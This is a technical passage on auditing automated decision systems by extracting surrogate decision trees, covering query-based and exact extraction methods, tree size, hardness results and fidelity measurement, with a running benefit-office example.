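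Bastani and colleagues compared the algorithm with CART on 12 problems, and the algorithm's trees matched the black box more closely on all 12. For classification, they measured the match with the F1 score, calculated against the black box's outputs. This score is twice the number of cases where the tree and the black box both output yes, divided by that same number plus the number of cases where only one does. A score of 1 means full agreement. The random forests in the table are models that combine the outputs of many decision trees by voting.

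| Data | Black box | Their algorithm (F1) | CART (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The largest improvement came on the smallest dataset, which had 97 prostate-cancer patients. That fits the explanation that CART runs out of data, although with so few patients, a few test cases can change the score. The improvement was 0.012 for the forest trained on 569 breast-cancer cases. New queries seem to help most when the auditor has few real inputs.

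### What the convergence theorem promises

Bastani and colleagues define the exact greedy tree, $T^*$, as the tree their algorithm would grow if unlimited queries let it calculate every gain exactly. They proved that for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number of samples $n$ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree and $T^*$ give the same answer on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

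Under the theorem, the extracted tree approaches $T^*$, which can still differ from the system. If an auditor limits the benefit-office tree to three leaves, the best greedy tree contains only the two legal conditions. With a million queries, the extracted tree's thresholds will be closer to 2,000 and 10,000, but the tree will still omit the hidden rule.

Greedy growth can miss a rule that a tree of the permitted size could represent. Suppose an office grants a claim when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and half of applicants meet each condition. A question about either condition leaves equal shares of grants and refusals on each side, so neither question has any gain. The algorithm stops with a single leaf, which is right half the time, although a tree with three questions would be right every time.

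The theorem shows that a sufficient $n$ exists but gives no formula for it. The agreement it describes is under the fitted mixture, which may differ from the distribution of real applicants. The theorem also assumes that the best question at each node is unique. This assumption fails for the benefit office at the first node, where income and savings tie exactly. The tie is harmless there because both orders lead to the same answers, but two runs could produce trees that look different.

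### Choosing among many trees

A tree can be faithful and still too big to read. This was the starting point for Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, who wanted network operators to be able to inspect models that detect attacks. They found that capping a tree's size in advance can cost it important rules, so their program, TRUSTEE, grows large trees first and cuts them down afterwards. It works with two nested loops:

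1. Record the black box's answers to the whole training dataset.
2. Draw a random part of the data, fit a CART tree to some of it, and test the tree on the rest.
3. Add the test cases that the tree got wrong to the data again, with the black box's answers, so that they weigh more in later rounds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree with the highest fidelity and prune it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to get several pruned trees, and return the one that agrees most, on average, with the others.

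As a starting point, Jacobs and colleagues suggest 50 rounds of the inner loop, 10 of the outer loop and 30% of the data per draw, which makes 500 trees. The final choice by agreement is meant to avoid a tree that owes its shape to one unlucky sample. (How much trees vary between runs is a subject for "Reading the tree".)

TRUSTEE queries the system only on inputs already in the dataset, so it can run on logged decisions. However, repeating a difficult case does not reveal how the system treats cases missing from the log. Repetition can also put copies of one record in both the training and test parts of a later draw, so an auditor should test the final tree on separate data.

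TRUSTEE's pruning method, top-*k*, ranks the branches by how many inputs they classify and keeps the first *k*. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the remaining branches often reflect chance patterns in the training data, and that a few large branches can be enough to expose a badly trained model. This is reasonable for learning how a model makes most of its decisions, but risky for finding rare faults. A complete tree for the benefit office has five leaves, which cover 50%, 25%, 23%, 1.8% and 0.2% of applicants, and the hidden rule is the 0.2% leaf. TRUSTEE would remove it with *k* = 3. The suggested *k* = 10 would keep it in this tree, but not in one with hundreds of larger branches.

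### Fixing the sample and the tree size in advance

With the methods so far, the auditor learns how good the tree is only after growing it. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2025) presents TREPAC, a program that lets the auditor first set how much disagreement to accept between the tree and the black box. TREPAC then calculates how many queries and questions to use. This gives the finished tree a probabilistic guarantee of fidelity, which is explained in "Measuring how faithful the tree is".

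The auditor sets limits on the tree's disagreement with the system, the chance that the guarantee fails, and the number of sampled cases the tree gets wrong. The tree size comes from a theorem by Kearns and Mansour about greedy trees, which contains a constant the auditor must choose. Ozaki and colleagues tried four values of this constant, which gave 3, 6, 10 and 18 internal nodes. A formula then gives the sample size, which rises with the number of errors allowed and the number of possible trees of that size. The number of possible trees matters because with more candidates there is a greater chance that a bad one fits the sample by luck.

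With 20% disagreement and a 10% chance of failure, a tree with 3 internal nodes needs 132 queries if it may make no errors on the sample, and 282 if it may make up to 15. A tree with 18 internal nodes needs 329 and 479 queries, respectively. A revised formula from Ozaki and colleagues raises the number from 187 to 204 for 3 internal nodes and up to 5 errors.

TREPAC then draws and labels the whole sample at once. It grows the tree much as CART does, but uses entropy, another measure of how mixed the answers are. It adds a question at a new node only if the node contains more than its share of the permitted errors. Growth stops when no such nodes remain, when the tree reaches its size limit, or when the errors on the sample fall to the permitted number.

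Ozaki and colleagues tested the program on four language models that had to fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, region and occupation. Larger trees made fewer errors on the sample. The tree needed 18 internal nodes to reproduce every sampled answer for all four models, and 10 to keep within 5 errors. But the test is little help in judging how many queries the method saves, since the template allows only 360 sentences. Five of the 16 sample sizes are larger than that, and an auditor could have tried every sentence.

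Because the sample is fixed, questions deep in the tree are based on few cases, which is the same weakness CART has. Ozaki and colleagues suggest combining their guarantee with TREPAN's queries at each node, but note that these queries would change the sample's distribution and complicate the analysis.

### When answers are slow or scarce

Some recent methods grow the tree while the system is in use. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), for example, describes a tree that replaces many of the calls to a language model acting as a supervisor. Each rule starts short, and the program lengthens it only when a new answer from the language model contradicts it. The program then adds the first feature, in a fixed order, on which the old and new cases differ. Once the model has confirmed a rule in more than one episode, the tree can answer in the model's place. If contradictions continue, the cases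 go back to the model. An auditor who receives logged decisions one at a time could grow a tree the same way, though the first feature that differs may not be the one that changed the answer.

*From Prompts to Trees* (2026) covers tasks with only a few labelled examples. A language model proposes rules from its background knowledge, and a statistical procedure arranges them into a tree. The tree inherits the language model's gaps and biases. If an auditor used such rules to describe another system, the rules would be guesses until that system's outputs confirmed them.

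A language model can also choose the queries. In Liu and Yang's stroke-prediction experiment, a run took a median of 16 minutes and 12 calls to the calculation tool. The language model's surrogate was closer to the audited model, measured by R², than a human analyst's was in 28 of 32 cases. The language model did worst on neural networks, although Liu and Yang had expected tree models to be the hardest to describe. These surrogates were additive formulas, so the result is only indirect evidence about tree surrogates.

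### How large the tree should be

Larger trees can usually follow a system more closely, but not in even steps. For the benefit office, a greedy tree with exact thresholds agrees with the software on these shares of applicants:

| Leaves | Question added | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (refuse everyone) | 75.2% |
| 2 | income | 75.2% |
| 3 | savings | 99.8% |
| 4 | recent move | 99.8% |
| 5 | age under 25 | 100% |

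The income question raises fidelity only when the savings question follows it, and the recent-move question raises it only when the age question follows. An auditor who stops growing the tree as soon as a question fails to raise fidelity will stop at one leaf. It is safer to grow a larger tree first and prune it, or to compare trees of several sizes.

Pruning makes a tree easier to read but can reduce its fidelity. TRUSTEE's unpruned tree for a random forest that classifies network attacks had 899 nodes, which Jacobs and colleagues considered largely impossible to understand. For another system, which scores how unusual network traffic is, they cut the tree to its top three branches, and fidelity (measured as R²) fell from 0.99 to 0.94. A reader who wants the main logic of the system may accept that loss.

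People can read trees of moderate size. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about a 31-node tree for diabetes risk and about a shorter list of if-then rules. The students did at least as well with the tree as with the list. One question asked which parts of the model applied to patients on arthritis medication, and 91% answered correctly for the tree, compared with 65% for the list. These readers were trained, so a court or a claimant might need a smaller tree.

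A bigger surrogate is not always more faithful. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) fitted a tree with 199 nodes to a controller that decides how to connect parts of a power grid. The tree matched the controller's top choice in 78.3% of test situations, compared with 63.3% for a random forest with 190,628 nodes. This is probably because the training answers were random draws from the controller's options, three per situation, and the forest averaged over answers that disagreed.

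Greedy growth may also waste nodes. Vidal and Ferry review programs that search for the best possible tree of a given size instead of choosing one question at a time. Several studies found that such trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. GOSDT, MurTree and STreeD reuse solutions to smaller problems and skip any group of trees that provably cannot beat the best one found so far. SPLIT runs the exact search only for the upper levels of the tree and grows the rest greedily, which is much faster and comes close to the optimum. An exact search would find the three-question tree for the office that grants claims when exactly one condition holds.

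Vidal and Ferry point out that an auditor could fit these trees to a system's answers by using them in place of the true outcomes. The program would then look for the tree $g$ that minimises

$$L(g,h) + \lambda R(g),$$

where $L$ measures disagreement with the system $h$, $R$ measures the size of the tree, and the auditor chooses λ, the price of size. If $L$ is the share of answers that differ and $R$ is the number of leaves, the hidden rule at the benefit office costs two extra leaves and corrects 0.2% of answers. For any λ above 0.001, the optimal tree leaves it out. The proof of optimality also covers only the recorded answers, so if the sample contains no recent movers under 25, the best tree for that sample has no reason to mention them.

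## When the system's exact rules can be recovered

A tree grown by the methods of the last section agrees with the system on most inputs. Under some conditions an auditor can get a tree that agrees on all of them. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* calls this functionally equivalent extraction: if $f$ is the system and $\hat f$ the tree, then

$$\hat f(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } x.$$

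The tree and the system may still work differently inside, but they would give any applicant, real or invented, the same answer. The auditor can therefore search the tree for breaches instead of the system (see "What it proves when the tree meets the specification").

### Why queries alone are not enough

A system with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose an auditor has tried all but one and the system answered "grant" every time. The last answer is still unknown, because the system may have a special rule for that one input. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because another system could always give the same answers to those queries and a different answer to an input the auditor skipped.

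Exact recovery requires an assumption about the system's form, so that its outputs for some inputs determine its outputs for others. The usual assumption is that the system is a decision tree of limited size, or a combination of trees, and that it always gives the same output for the same input. Queries can refute this assumption but can't confirm it, so the auditor needs other evidence for it, such as technical documentation.

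The assumption is powerful when the inputs are yes-or-no. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions on any path. In a tree of depth $d$, a path fixes at most $d$ inputs and leaves the rest free, so every leaf covers at least $1/2^d$ of all possible input combinations. With 20 inputs, a special rule for just one of the 1,048,576 combinations would need a path that asks about all 20.

The benefit office's form might have 20 yes-or-no fields, four of which record whether income is at most 2,000, whether savings are at most 10,000, whether the applicant recently moved, and whether the applicant is under 25. The software's tree has depth 4, so the leaf with the wrongful refusals covers 1/16 of the possible forms but only 0.2% of applicants. If the auditor fills in every field by coin toss, 47 queries give a 95% chance of reaching that leaf. Drawing applicants in their real proportions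 would take 1,497 queries for the same chance.

### Learning a tree of limited depth

Reaching every leaf does not yet tell the auditor which fields led there. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, solve this for trees of depth at most $d$ over $n$ yes-or-no features. Their randomised method has three steps:

1. Assign the features at random to $8V^2$ groups, where $V$ is the largest number of features that could affect the answer. In each query, give all the features in a group the same value. With this many groups, the chance that two relevant features share one is below 1/16.
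2. Learn how the answer depends on the groups, using an existing algorithm.
3. For each group that matters, take two queries that differ only in that group and get different answers. Then search the group for the feature responsible.

Suppose one group contains eight fields, including the one for a recent move. The office gives a qualified 22-year-old the money when all eight are set to no and refuses when all eight are set to yes. The auditor then sets only four of them to yes. If the office refuses, the responsible field is among those four, and otherwise it is among the other four. Two more queries, splitting the remaining fields the same way, identify it.

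The method takes about $2^{2d} + 2^d \log n$ queries, ignoring smaller factors in the first term. Any method needs at least on the order of $2^d \log n$. The number of features matters little, since doubling it adds about one query for each relevant feature. Depth matters much more, because each extra level can quadruple the first term. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon also give a version that uses no randomness and so cannot fail by chance, but the first term of its bound is $2^{5.83d}$. For a tree of depth 4, that is about 10 million queries, more than the number of possible forms.

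These algorithms return a formula equivalent to the system's tree, but it may not be a tree itself. The deterministic version, for example, returns a sum of products of features. At the benefit office, converting the formula to a tree is easy. Once the auditor knows that only four fields matter, 16 queries cover every combination of their values, and the auditor can write the tree from the answers.

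Deep trees are easier to learn if someone can also check the auditor's proposed rules. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), efficient exact algorithms exist for trees with a moderate number of leaves when the learner may also ask "equivalence queries". In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete set of rules and receives either a confirmation or an input on which the rules fail. An outside auditor usually has no one who can answer these queries.

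### Following leaf identifiers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that returned a detailed confidence score with each prediction. A decision tree gives the same score to every input in a leaf, so the prediction and score together can identify the leaf. Their path-finding method uses these identifiers to copy a tree exactly. They describe it as a way to steal models, but an auditor can use it too.

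Suppose the benefit office's letters carry such a score, and it differs for each of the software's five leaves:

| Identifier | Applicants in the leaf | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | qualified, not recently moved | grant |
| B | income above 2,000 | refuse |
| C | income at most 2,000, savings above 10,000 | refuse |
| D | qualified, recently moved, 25 or older | grant |
| E | qualified, recently moved, under 25 | refuse |

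The auditor starts with any applicant, say a 40-year-old who has not moved and has an income of 1,500 and savings of 4,000. The letter shows identifier A. The auditor now changes one field at a time and puts the others back:

- **Income.** An income of 0 gives A, and 20,000 gives B, so there is a threshold in between. The auditor tries 10,000, then 5,000, and keeps halving the interval. About 15 queries locate the threshold to the nearest unit.
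- **Savings.** The same search finds the threshold at 10,000 and leaf C beyond it.
- **Recent move.** Changing "no" to "yes" gives D. The answer is still "grant", but the new identifier reveals that the software has asked a question about moves.
- **Age.** Ages 18 and 87 both give A. A leaf is a single block of inputs, so if both ends of the range fall in it, everything between them does too.

This completes the rule for A. The auditor then repeats the procedure, starting from one applicant in each newly found leaf. In leaf D, lowering the applicant's age to 18 gives E, and a search finds the threshold at 25. The auditor finds no further leaves, so the tree is complete and includes the hidden rule.

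Tramèr and colleagues prove that the method cannot miss a leaf if all identifiers differ and no two thresholds are closer together than the search can resolve. Suppose it did miss one. Among the leaves it found, take the one whose path follows the missing leaf's path furthest before the two split at some question. When the auditor varied the feature in that question, the search must have found a leaf on the missing leaf's side. That leaf's path follows the missing leaf's path further, which contradicts the choice of leaf.

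They tested the method on eight trees that users of the prediction service BigML had made public. They ran the trees on their own computers and used only information that the service would have returned. These are five of the results:

| What the tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, complete inputs | Agreement on test data | Queries, incomplete inputs allowed | Agreement on test data |
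|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 | 100% |
| Credit risk | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Steak preference | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |

When an input was incomplete, BigML's trees stopped at the first question about a missing field and returned the prediction and score stored there. An auditor can therefore start with an empty form and fill in one field at a time. Only the field in the tree's first question changes the response, so the auditor can identify that question and then work down the tree level by level. This usually took fewer queries than using complete inputs, and it also recovered trees in which many leaves had the same identifier.

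Perfect agreement on a large sample doesn't prove that an extracted tree is exactly equivalent to the original. The spam tree extracted with complete inputs agreed with the original on all 10,000 random inputs, but on only 87.20% of the test emails.

### When the system returns only its decision

If the benefit office's letters contain no score, the auditor can't tell leaf A from leaf D. Starting from the 40-year-old, the auditor finds the two legal thresholds. But as with the earlier paired queries, neither a recent move nor a lower age changes the answer on its own, so the search ends with a tree that exactly matches the law and misses the hidden rule.

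The auditor can improve the odds of finding the rule by repeating the search from other applicants. Any qualified applicant who is under 25 or recently moved will expose the rule when the auditor varies the other field. About 17% of qualified applicants meet one of these conditions, so 16 random starting points give a 95% chance of success. This takes far fewer queries than waiting for a wrongful refusal to appear in a random sample, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has no other, more deeply nested rules.

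Tramèr and colleagues compared tree extraction with and without identifiers only in theory, and did not test extraction from decisions alone. For yes-or-no features, path-finding needs a number of queries proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. The best method they knew of without identifiers needs a number that grows with $2^{\text{depth}}$. A tree that is one long chain of questions with 30 leaves has a depth of 29, and $2^{29}$ is about 537 million.

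Numerical features make the loss worse, because a leaf can be as narrow as a single value. Suppose software grants a payment to everyone except people with an income of exactly 1,437. A tree with two questions and three leaves can express this rule. If the auditor sees leaf identifiers, incomes of 0 and 20,000 give different leaves, and about 30 queries are enough to locate the thresholds on either side of 1,437. If the auditor sees only decisions, both incomes give "grant", and the auditor may have to try all 20,001 whole-number incomes in that range.

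*Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that this difference is general. In the paper, a learner must find the correct label for each of $n$ given points with $d$ features. If every leaf has its own label and the number of leaves is fixed, the learner needs on the order of $d + \log n$ queries, although the paper's bound grows exponentially with the number of leaves. If there are only two labels, some trees require on the order of $n$ queries, which is no better than asking about every point.

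### Asking for the nearest different outcome

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have to change for the decision to be different, for instance "you would have received the benefit with an income of 2,000". *From Counterfactuals to Trees* uses such answers to recover tree-based systems exactly, without leaf identifiers. The method works for single trees and also for random forests and other combinations of trees, which path-finding can't handle. It starts with the whole range of possible inputs as one region:

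1. Query the input at the centre of the region.
2. Request the nearest input within the region that gets a different answer.
3. If there is one, the features in which it differs from the centre reveal thresholds. Divide the region at those thresholds and treat each part as a new region.
4. If there is none, the whole region has one answer and becomes a leaf.

In the benefit office example, incomes range up to 20,000, savings up to 100,000 and ages from 18 to 87. The centre of these ranges is a person aged about 52 with an income of 10,000 and savings of 50,000, whom the office refuses. The nearest person it pays has an income of 2,000 and savings of 10,000, so the auditor learns both legal thresholds from the first reply. The auditor then turns to the region of qualified applicants. The person at its centre is about 52, has not recently moved and is paid. The nearest person in the region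 whom the office refuses is a 24-year-old who recently moved. Seven requests can be enough to recover the entire tree and confirm that each of its five leaves has a single answer.

Those confirmations make the result exact. The reply "no input in this region gets a different answer" rules out even a single exception in the region, whereas the auditor learns about only one input from an ordinary query.

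The guarantee holds only if the explanation service finds the nearest input in the region the auditor names and reports the result accurately. A fairly close example is not enough, nor is a search that checks only a sample of inputs and finds nothing. In the experiments, an optimisation program with full access to the model computed the service's replies.

The experiments with forests used five features from COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal-risk assessments. On average over repeated runs, the method needed 74 requests for forests of 5 trees, 148 for 50 trees and 130 for 100 trees. The 50-tree forests had more than 9,000 nodes on average, but many of these were redundant. Two older methods that fit a surrogate to counterfactuals matched the forests on 98% to 100% of the test data after 3,000 requests, but without proof of equivalence. For single trees, the new method usually needed far fewer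 requests than path-finding needed queries, though the gap narrowed for large trees on the datasets with the most features. However, each request requires much more work from the system's owner than a query does.

The number of requests can grow very large when a system has thresholds on many features. For some systems with ten features and two thresholds on each, the method needs 118,097 requests, while someone who already knew the rules could confirm them with 41. The paper also proves that no other method that keeps dividing regions in this way has a better worst-case ratio between these two numbers. COMPAS has only five features, so it is a mild test of this weakness.

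### One tree for a whole forest

Someone with full access to a random forest can replace it with a single tree without querying it. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer look for the smallest tree that gives the same output as the forest on every possible input. The term "born-again tree" comes from Breiman and Shang, whose 1996 version was approximate.

For example, a forest might have three trees that each check one condition, and grant a claim if at least two of them vote for it. A single tree that makes the same decisions needs five questions, with up to three on any path. Vidal and colleagues prove that the shallowest equivalent tree is never deeper than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. The tree in this example reaches that limit, but the trees for larger forests are usually much shallower than their limits.

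Their program first collects every threshold in the forest. These thresholds cut the space of inputs into cells, and the forest gives one answer throughout each cell. The program then works out the smallest depth Φ for a region $R$ made up of cells:

$$\Phi(R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if all cells in } R \text{ have the same answer,}\\[2pt] \min\limits_{\text{splits of } R}\bigl(1+\max\{\Phi(R_1),\Phi(R_2)\}\bigr) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

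where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two parts that a split produces. The program saves work in the same ways as the exact searches in "Growing the tree". It needs these savings, because five features with nine thresholds each already produce 100,000 cells and about 503 million regions.

The program needs access to the forest to get the list of thresholds. An outsider sees only the result of the vote. If the outsider's list lacks one threshold, two cells merge into one that may contain both answers, and the tree may be wrong in part of that merged cell. However, an outsider who has already recovered an exact tree from counterfactuals can read the thresholds off it and run the same search for a smaller tree.

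Exactness can make a tree harder to read. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) points out that born-again trees contain many regions that contribute little to classifying actual samples. Pruning these regions shortens the tree but makes it inexact, and a leaf without any samples may still affect real people.

### Why a small exact tree is hard to find

An auditor would like a tree that is exact and as small as possible, but finding one can be very hard even when a small exact tree exists. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, consider a system that has $n$ yes-or-no inputs and is equivalent to a tree of size $s$. A program may query the system and also receives random examples from some distribution. It must find a tree of size at most $s$. The tree may even disagree with the system on some inputs, as long as their share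 under that distribution stays below a certain constant. They prove that if such a program ran in polynomial time for every system and every distribution, then a randomised program could efficiently solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

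The proof starts from a network of people in which some pairs are linked. An input lists some of these people, and the system answers "yes" exactly when the list consists of two linked people. In any tree that matches the system, the path for an empty list must end in "no". If Anna and Ben were linked and that path included no question about either of them, the list "Anna, Ben" would follow the same path and wrongly get "no". The path must therefore include a question about at least one person from every linked pair. A set of people that includes at least one from every linked pair is called a vertex cover, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as SAT. Koch and colleagues modify the system so that the size of its smallest tree closely follows the size of the smallest vertex cover. A program that always found the smallest tree would then solve the vertex-cover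 problem too.

Allowing a somewhat larger tree doesn't remove the difficulty. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) extends the result to trees that are larger than necessary by any constant factor, such as two or ten, with a permitted error that depends on the factor. This assumes NP ≠ RP, meaning that randomised programs cannot efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Under the stronger assumption that SAT has no randomised algorithm running in quasi-polynomial time (somewhat slower than polynomial), the factor can grow with $s$, as $2^{(\log s)^\gamma}$ for any constant γ below 1.

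The 2023 result holds even if the program receives a complete description of the system and the distribution, and even if that description is itself a decision tree. An auditor who has recovered an exact but unwieldy tree can therefore still find it computationally hard to make the tree small.

The distribution of inputs makes a large difference, though. If each yes-or-no input is independently and equally likely to be yes or no, an algorithm that Koch and colleagues cite finds a small and nearly exact tree in almost polynomial time. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a somewhat slower algorithm that also tests whether the inputs follow that distribution. Real applicants' answers rarely follow it. At the benefit office, for example, only 8% of applicants recently moved, so a tree that is nearly exact on forms with random answers may do worse on real ones.

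All these hardness results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry stress that an NP-hard problem can still be manageable in practice, and report that leading solvers for one common class of optimisation problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. The born-again program's task is also NP-hard, but the program found provably smallest trees for many real datasets. When four fields are relevant, as at the benefit office, a computer can find the smallest tree almost instantly.

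Some systems have no small tree that matches them exactly, even when their rule fits in one sentence. For example, if an office grants a claim when at least six of eleven conditions hold, the smallest tree that always gives the same answers has 924 leaves.

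## Measuring how faithful the tree is

An auditor cannot judge how faithful a surrogate tree is by whether its rules look sensible. Suppose a tree for the benefit office refuses everyone under 25 who recently moved. This looks like a mistake, but it could be the software's or the tree's. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, note that people cannot confidently tell these two cases apart, and that plausible explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model. They reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. A surrogate tree is easier to evaluate than most explanations, because the auditor can run it on the same inputs as the system and count how often the outputs match.

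### Agreement with the system

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the system give the same answer. Ozaki and colleagues distinguish the share in a particular set of examples from the probability under a distribution of inputs. For a tree $T$, a system $f$ and an input distribution $D$, the second is

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D(T,f)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,T(x)=f(x)\,].$$

The auditor wants to know this probability but can only observe the share in a sample, which is an estimate of it.

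Accuracy measures how often a tree's answers are correct, whereas fidelity measures how often they match the system's. At the benefit office, the correct answers are those the law requires. A three-leaf tree that states the official rule exactly, called the legal tree below, has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 99.8%. The five-leaf tree that includes the hidden rule has an accuracy of 99.8% and a fidelity of 100%. An auditor who chose between them by accuracy would pick the legal tree, which conceals the fault. Similar accuracy doesn't imply high fidelity. If a tree and a system are each wrong on 10% of cases, but on different cases, they disagree on 20%.

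A single overall figure can hide large differences between groups, so it helps to calculate fidelity separately for each answer, each leaf and each group of people. For the legal tree, the results are:

| Applicants counted | Share on which the legal tree and the software agree |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 99.8% |
| Those the software pays | 100% |
| Those the software refuses | 99.7% |
| Those in the tree's "grant" leaf | 99.2% |
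| Under 25 and recently moved | 75% |
| Under 25, recently moved and qualified | 0% |

*ReasonX* uses the figure for a leaf, which is the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer as the leaf. This figure is the easiest to get because a tree-growing program already records how mixed the answers in each leaf are. The last two rows are more revealing, but only an auditor who already suspects a problem involving the group would think to calculate them.

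The F1 score, introduced in "Growing the tree", ignores the cases where the tree and the system both output "no", which makes it useful when one answer is much more common than the other. A tree that predicts refusal for every applicant matches the office's decision on 75.2% of them, but its F1 score for grants is 0. The legal tree scores 0.996, so F1 barely reveals the hidden rule.

When a system returns a number, such as a risk score, exact agreement is too strict a test. The usual measure is then

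$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i)-T(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the system's average score. A tree that always predicts this average gets 0, and a perfect copy gets 1. R² depends on how widely the scores vary as well as on the size of the tree's errors. If the errors have a root mean square of 5 points, R² is 0.94 when the system's scores have a standard deviation of 20, but 0.75 when the standard deviation is 10. If the office pays everyone above a cut-off, the auditor should also compare the decisions, because a small error in the score can move someone across the line.

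### The same tree on different inputs

Fidelity always depends on the input distribution. The legal tree and the office's software stay the same in every row of this table, and only the choice of test inputs changes:

| Test inputs | Fidelity of the legal tree |
|---|---|
| Drawn evenly, with income up to 20,000 and savings up to 100,000 | 99.95% |
| Real applicants | 99.8% |
| Drawn evenly, with income up to 4,000 and savings up to 20,000 | 98.75% |
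| Forms with each yes-or-no field filled in by coin toss | 93.75% |
| Half recent movers under 25, half other applicants | 87.5% |

An auditor can raise the figure from 87.5% to 99.95% without falsifying anything, just by choosing different test inputs. A report of fidelity should therefore say where the test inputs came from, and readers should ask whether those inputs resemble the people the system decides about.

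An auditor who has over-sampled a group can reweight fidelity the same way the rate of wrongful refusals is reweighted in "Choosing the inputs and checking the answers". This works only if the test inputs within each group resemble the real people in it.

### Why the tree stops at 99.8%

The legal tree does not explain 0.8% of the cases in its "grant" leaf. Splitting that leaf on whether the applicant recently moved would lower impurity within the leaf by 0.00147, the figure given in "Growing the tree".

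Only a quarter of applicants reach this leaf. Across the whole tree, the gain is a quarter as large:

| Question, in the order a greedy program adds them | Gain across the whole tree |
|---|---|
| Income at most 2,000? | 0.123 |
| Savings at most 10,000? | 0.246 |
| Recently moved? | 0.00037 |
| Under 25? | 0.0036 |

Many tree-growing programs let the user set a minimum gain, so that the tree doesn't add questions that only fit chance patterns. If the program measures gain across the whole tree and the minimum is 0.001, it rejects the question about moving and stops. It never gets to the question about age, which would have passed with a gain nearly ten times as large. Asking about age first doesn't help, because the gain from that question would then be only 0.00029. A minimum of 0.01 keeps the hidden rule out of the tree even if the program measures gain within the leaf alone.

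Lowering the minimum to 0.0003 would admit the rule, but with a small sample it would also admit irrelevant questions such as the one about house numbers in "Growing the tree". The auditor can instead look at the cases where the legal tree and the software disagree. In 5,000 logged decisions there would be about 10, all of them people under 25 who recently moved. This is unlikely to be chance, since that group makes up only 0.8% of applicants.

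### Testing on fresh inputs

A tree usually agrees with the system more often on the cases used to grow it than on new ones, because the program chose the tree's questions to fit those cases. The simplest remedy is to draw new random inputs after the tree is finished and count how often the tree and the system disagree on them.

Suppose the tree and the system disagree on a share ε of inputs. The chance that $m$ independent random inputs reveal no disagreement is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the auditor accepts a chance δ of being misled, a test without disagreements therefore supports the conclusion that

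$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

For 3,000 queries and δ = 5%, the limit is 2.996/3,000, or about 0.1%. The legal tree disagrees with the software on 0.2% of applicants, so there is only a 0.25% chance that 3,000 random queries would turn up no disagreement.

The result limits how common disagreements can be, but it doesn't show which applicants they affect. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 wrong predictions per 100,000 applicants, and all 100 could be in one small group. If a different hidden rule affected 0.05% of applicants, a 3,000-query test would miss it 22% of the time.

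*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the general version, which also covers tests that find disagreements. For $k$ disagreements, the limit is the largest disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer would occur with probability at least δ. With 6 disagreements in 3,000 queries, the average number the legal tree would produce, the 95% limit is about 0.39%.

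He warns against the common shortcut of using the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations as the interval. When a test finds no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the shortcut implies that the tree is perfect, however few cases were tested. When he applied it to decision trees trained on standard datasets, some intervals also extended below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for an error rate.

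Langford's bound applies to any tree, however the system works internally, provided that the auditor fixes the tree before seeing the test answers and the test cases are independent draws from the distribution of interest. An auditor who samples the queries can ensure independence. Logged decisions may not be independent, because claims from the same household, or from a week when the software had a fault, can resemble one another.

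A random test gives little evidence about small leaves. The leaf that contains the wrongful refusals covers 0.2% of applicants, so about 6 of 3,000 random queries reach it. Even if the tree and the system agree on all 6, the disagreement rate in that leaf could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The leaf's training cases are worse evidence, because the tree-fitting program used them to choose the leaf's boundaries.

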